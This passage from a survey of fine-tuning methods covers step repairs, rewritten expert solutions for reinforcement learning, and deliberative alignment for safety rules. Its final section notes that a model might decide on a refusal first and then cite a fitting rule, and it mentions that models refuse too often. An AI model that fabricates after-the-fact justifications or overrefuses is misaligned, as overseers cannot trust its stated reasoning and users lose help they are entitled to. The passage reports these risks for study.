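Yang and colleagues first tested the repairs on 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Continuing from the original wrong step, the model succeeded in 0.07% of new attempts and solved 29 of the problems at least once. With the repair, it succeeded in 1.56% and solved 80. Repairs written without the reference solution raised the success rate to only 0.17%.

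The researchers trained the model only on repairs that did not reveal the final answer and from which the model could reach that answer at least once in 32 tries. Including the rest of the successful solution in the training text nearly halved the number of problems the model could solve afterwards. The researchers suspect that copying a complete ending makes the model explore less.

Each model then received the same amount of reinforcement learning. The averages below cover four tests, two of which allow eight attempts per problem. Unlike the paper's own average, they exclude the score on the training problems.

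| Training before reinforcement learning | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| SFT on reference solutions | 11.6% | 21.2% |
| SFT on whole solutions rewritten by the model | 15.5% | 28.7% |
| SFT on single-step repairs | 25.6% | 34.9% |

Without any training, the model averaged 25.1%. SFT on the reference solutions lowered its score so much that reinforcement learning did not bring it back to that level. Rewriting whole solutions avoided most of the damage, but the model still did worse than it would have without SFT. This agrees with Mendes and colleagues' finding that ordinary SFT on rewritten solutions generalises badly.

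The repaired attempts were also the most probable text under the original model, followed by the rewritten solutions and then the reference solutions. Yang and colleagues note that the order of the results closely follows this ranking, but they do not claim that one causes the other. The repairs also differ from the other two in that they stop early and concentrate on a known mistake.

### When the rewriting changes the meaning

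In *SuperRL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a failed attempt to stabilize training by rewriting expert solutions. Adding these solutions to the groups of attempts that GRPO compares had made training unstable, so they had the current model rewrite each one to bring it closer to the model's own distribution. The rewriting often changed the meaning, especially in problems with several steps. The program still gave each rewritten version the reward that the expert's version had earned, so a rewritten pen solution that ended in 333 would have counted as correct.

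Rewriting the solutions brought no improvement, though the paper gives no figures for this test. Checking the new answers would have caught some of the errors, so the result is a reason not to reward unchecked text, but it doesn't show that rewriting cannot work.

Liu and colleagues' final method applies ordinary SFT to the original solutions only for problems where every attempt by the model has failed, and uses reinforcement learning for the rest. It outperformed reinforcement learning alone in 24 of 35 comparisons. Unaltered outside solutions can therefore help when used sparingly, although models wrote some of the solutions used here.

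A safer kind of rewriting keeps the expert's decision and replaces only the reasoning. In *WEASEL*, Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to use websites by learning from recorded expert actions, such as which button to click. They replaced the original reasoning for each action with reasoning the model wrote itself. With training examples selected by the researchers, success on WebArena-Lite rose from 17.0% with the original reasoning to 21.2% with the model's own. With randomly chosen examples, it rose from 16.5% to 18.2%. The expert's action stays the same, but the model may still invent a reason for it.

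*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar experiment in programming. A Qwen model wrote new reasoning to fit answers by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher on two programming tests when trained on this reasoning than when trained on Fable's own. This is weak evidence, because the paper promotes a data service and each result comes from one training run. The score of the student trained on Fable's reasoning also fell by 28 points between two checkpoints and then recovered.

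### Safety rules in place of solutions

Developers use the same approach to teach models safety rules. In 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, in which a reasoning model received prompts containing a request and the relevant rules, and reasoned about how the rules applied as it answered. A judge model that also saw the rules scored the results and filtered out the poor ones. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning.

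*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes this work as the first to produce detailed safety reasoning in this way. The method removes the need to include a long list of policies in every prompt.

Rules are in one respect better suited to this treatment than solutions, because the same rules apply to many requests. A model can memorise the rules during training and recall them later, but it cannot recall the solution to a competition problem it has never seen.

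Faked steps are still a risk. A model might settle on a refusal first and then cite whichever rule fits. A judge that reads the reasoning can tell whether the rule applies, but not whether it led to the decision.

Several teams have since built similar datasets for the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. One group mixed refusals with mathematics problems to keep a model from refusing too often. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off* objects that SFT gives as much weight to repeating the rules as to analysing the request.

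*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies a variant in which a stronger reasoning model writes the training text for a weaker student. Training on another model's text can make the student worse at mathematics, so developers who use this variant should test the student's reasoning as well as its refusals.
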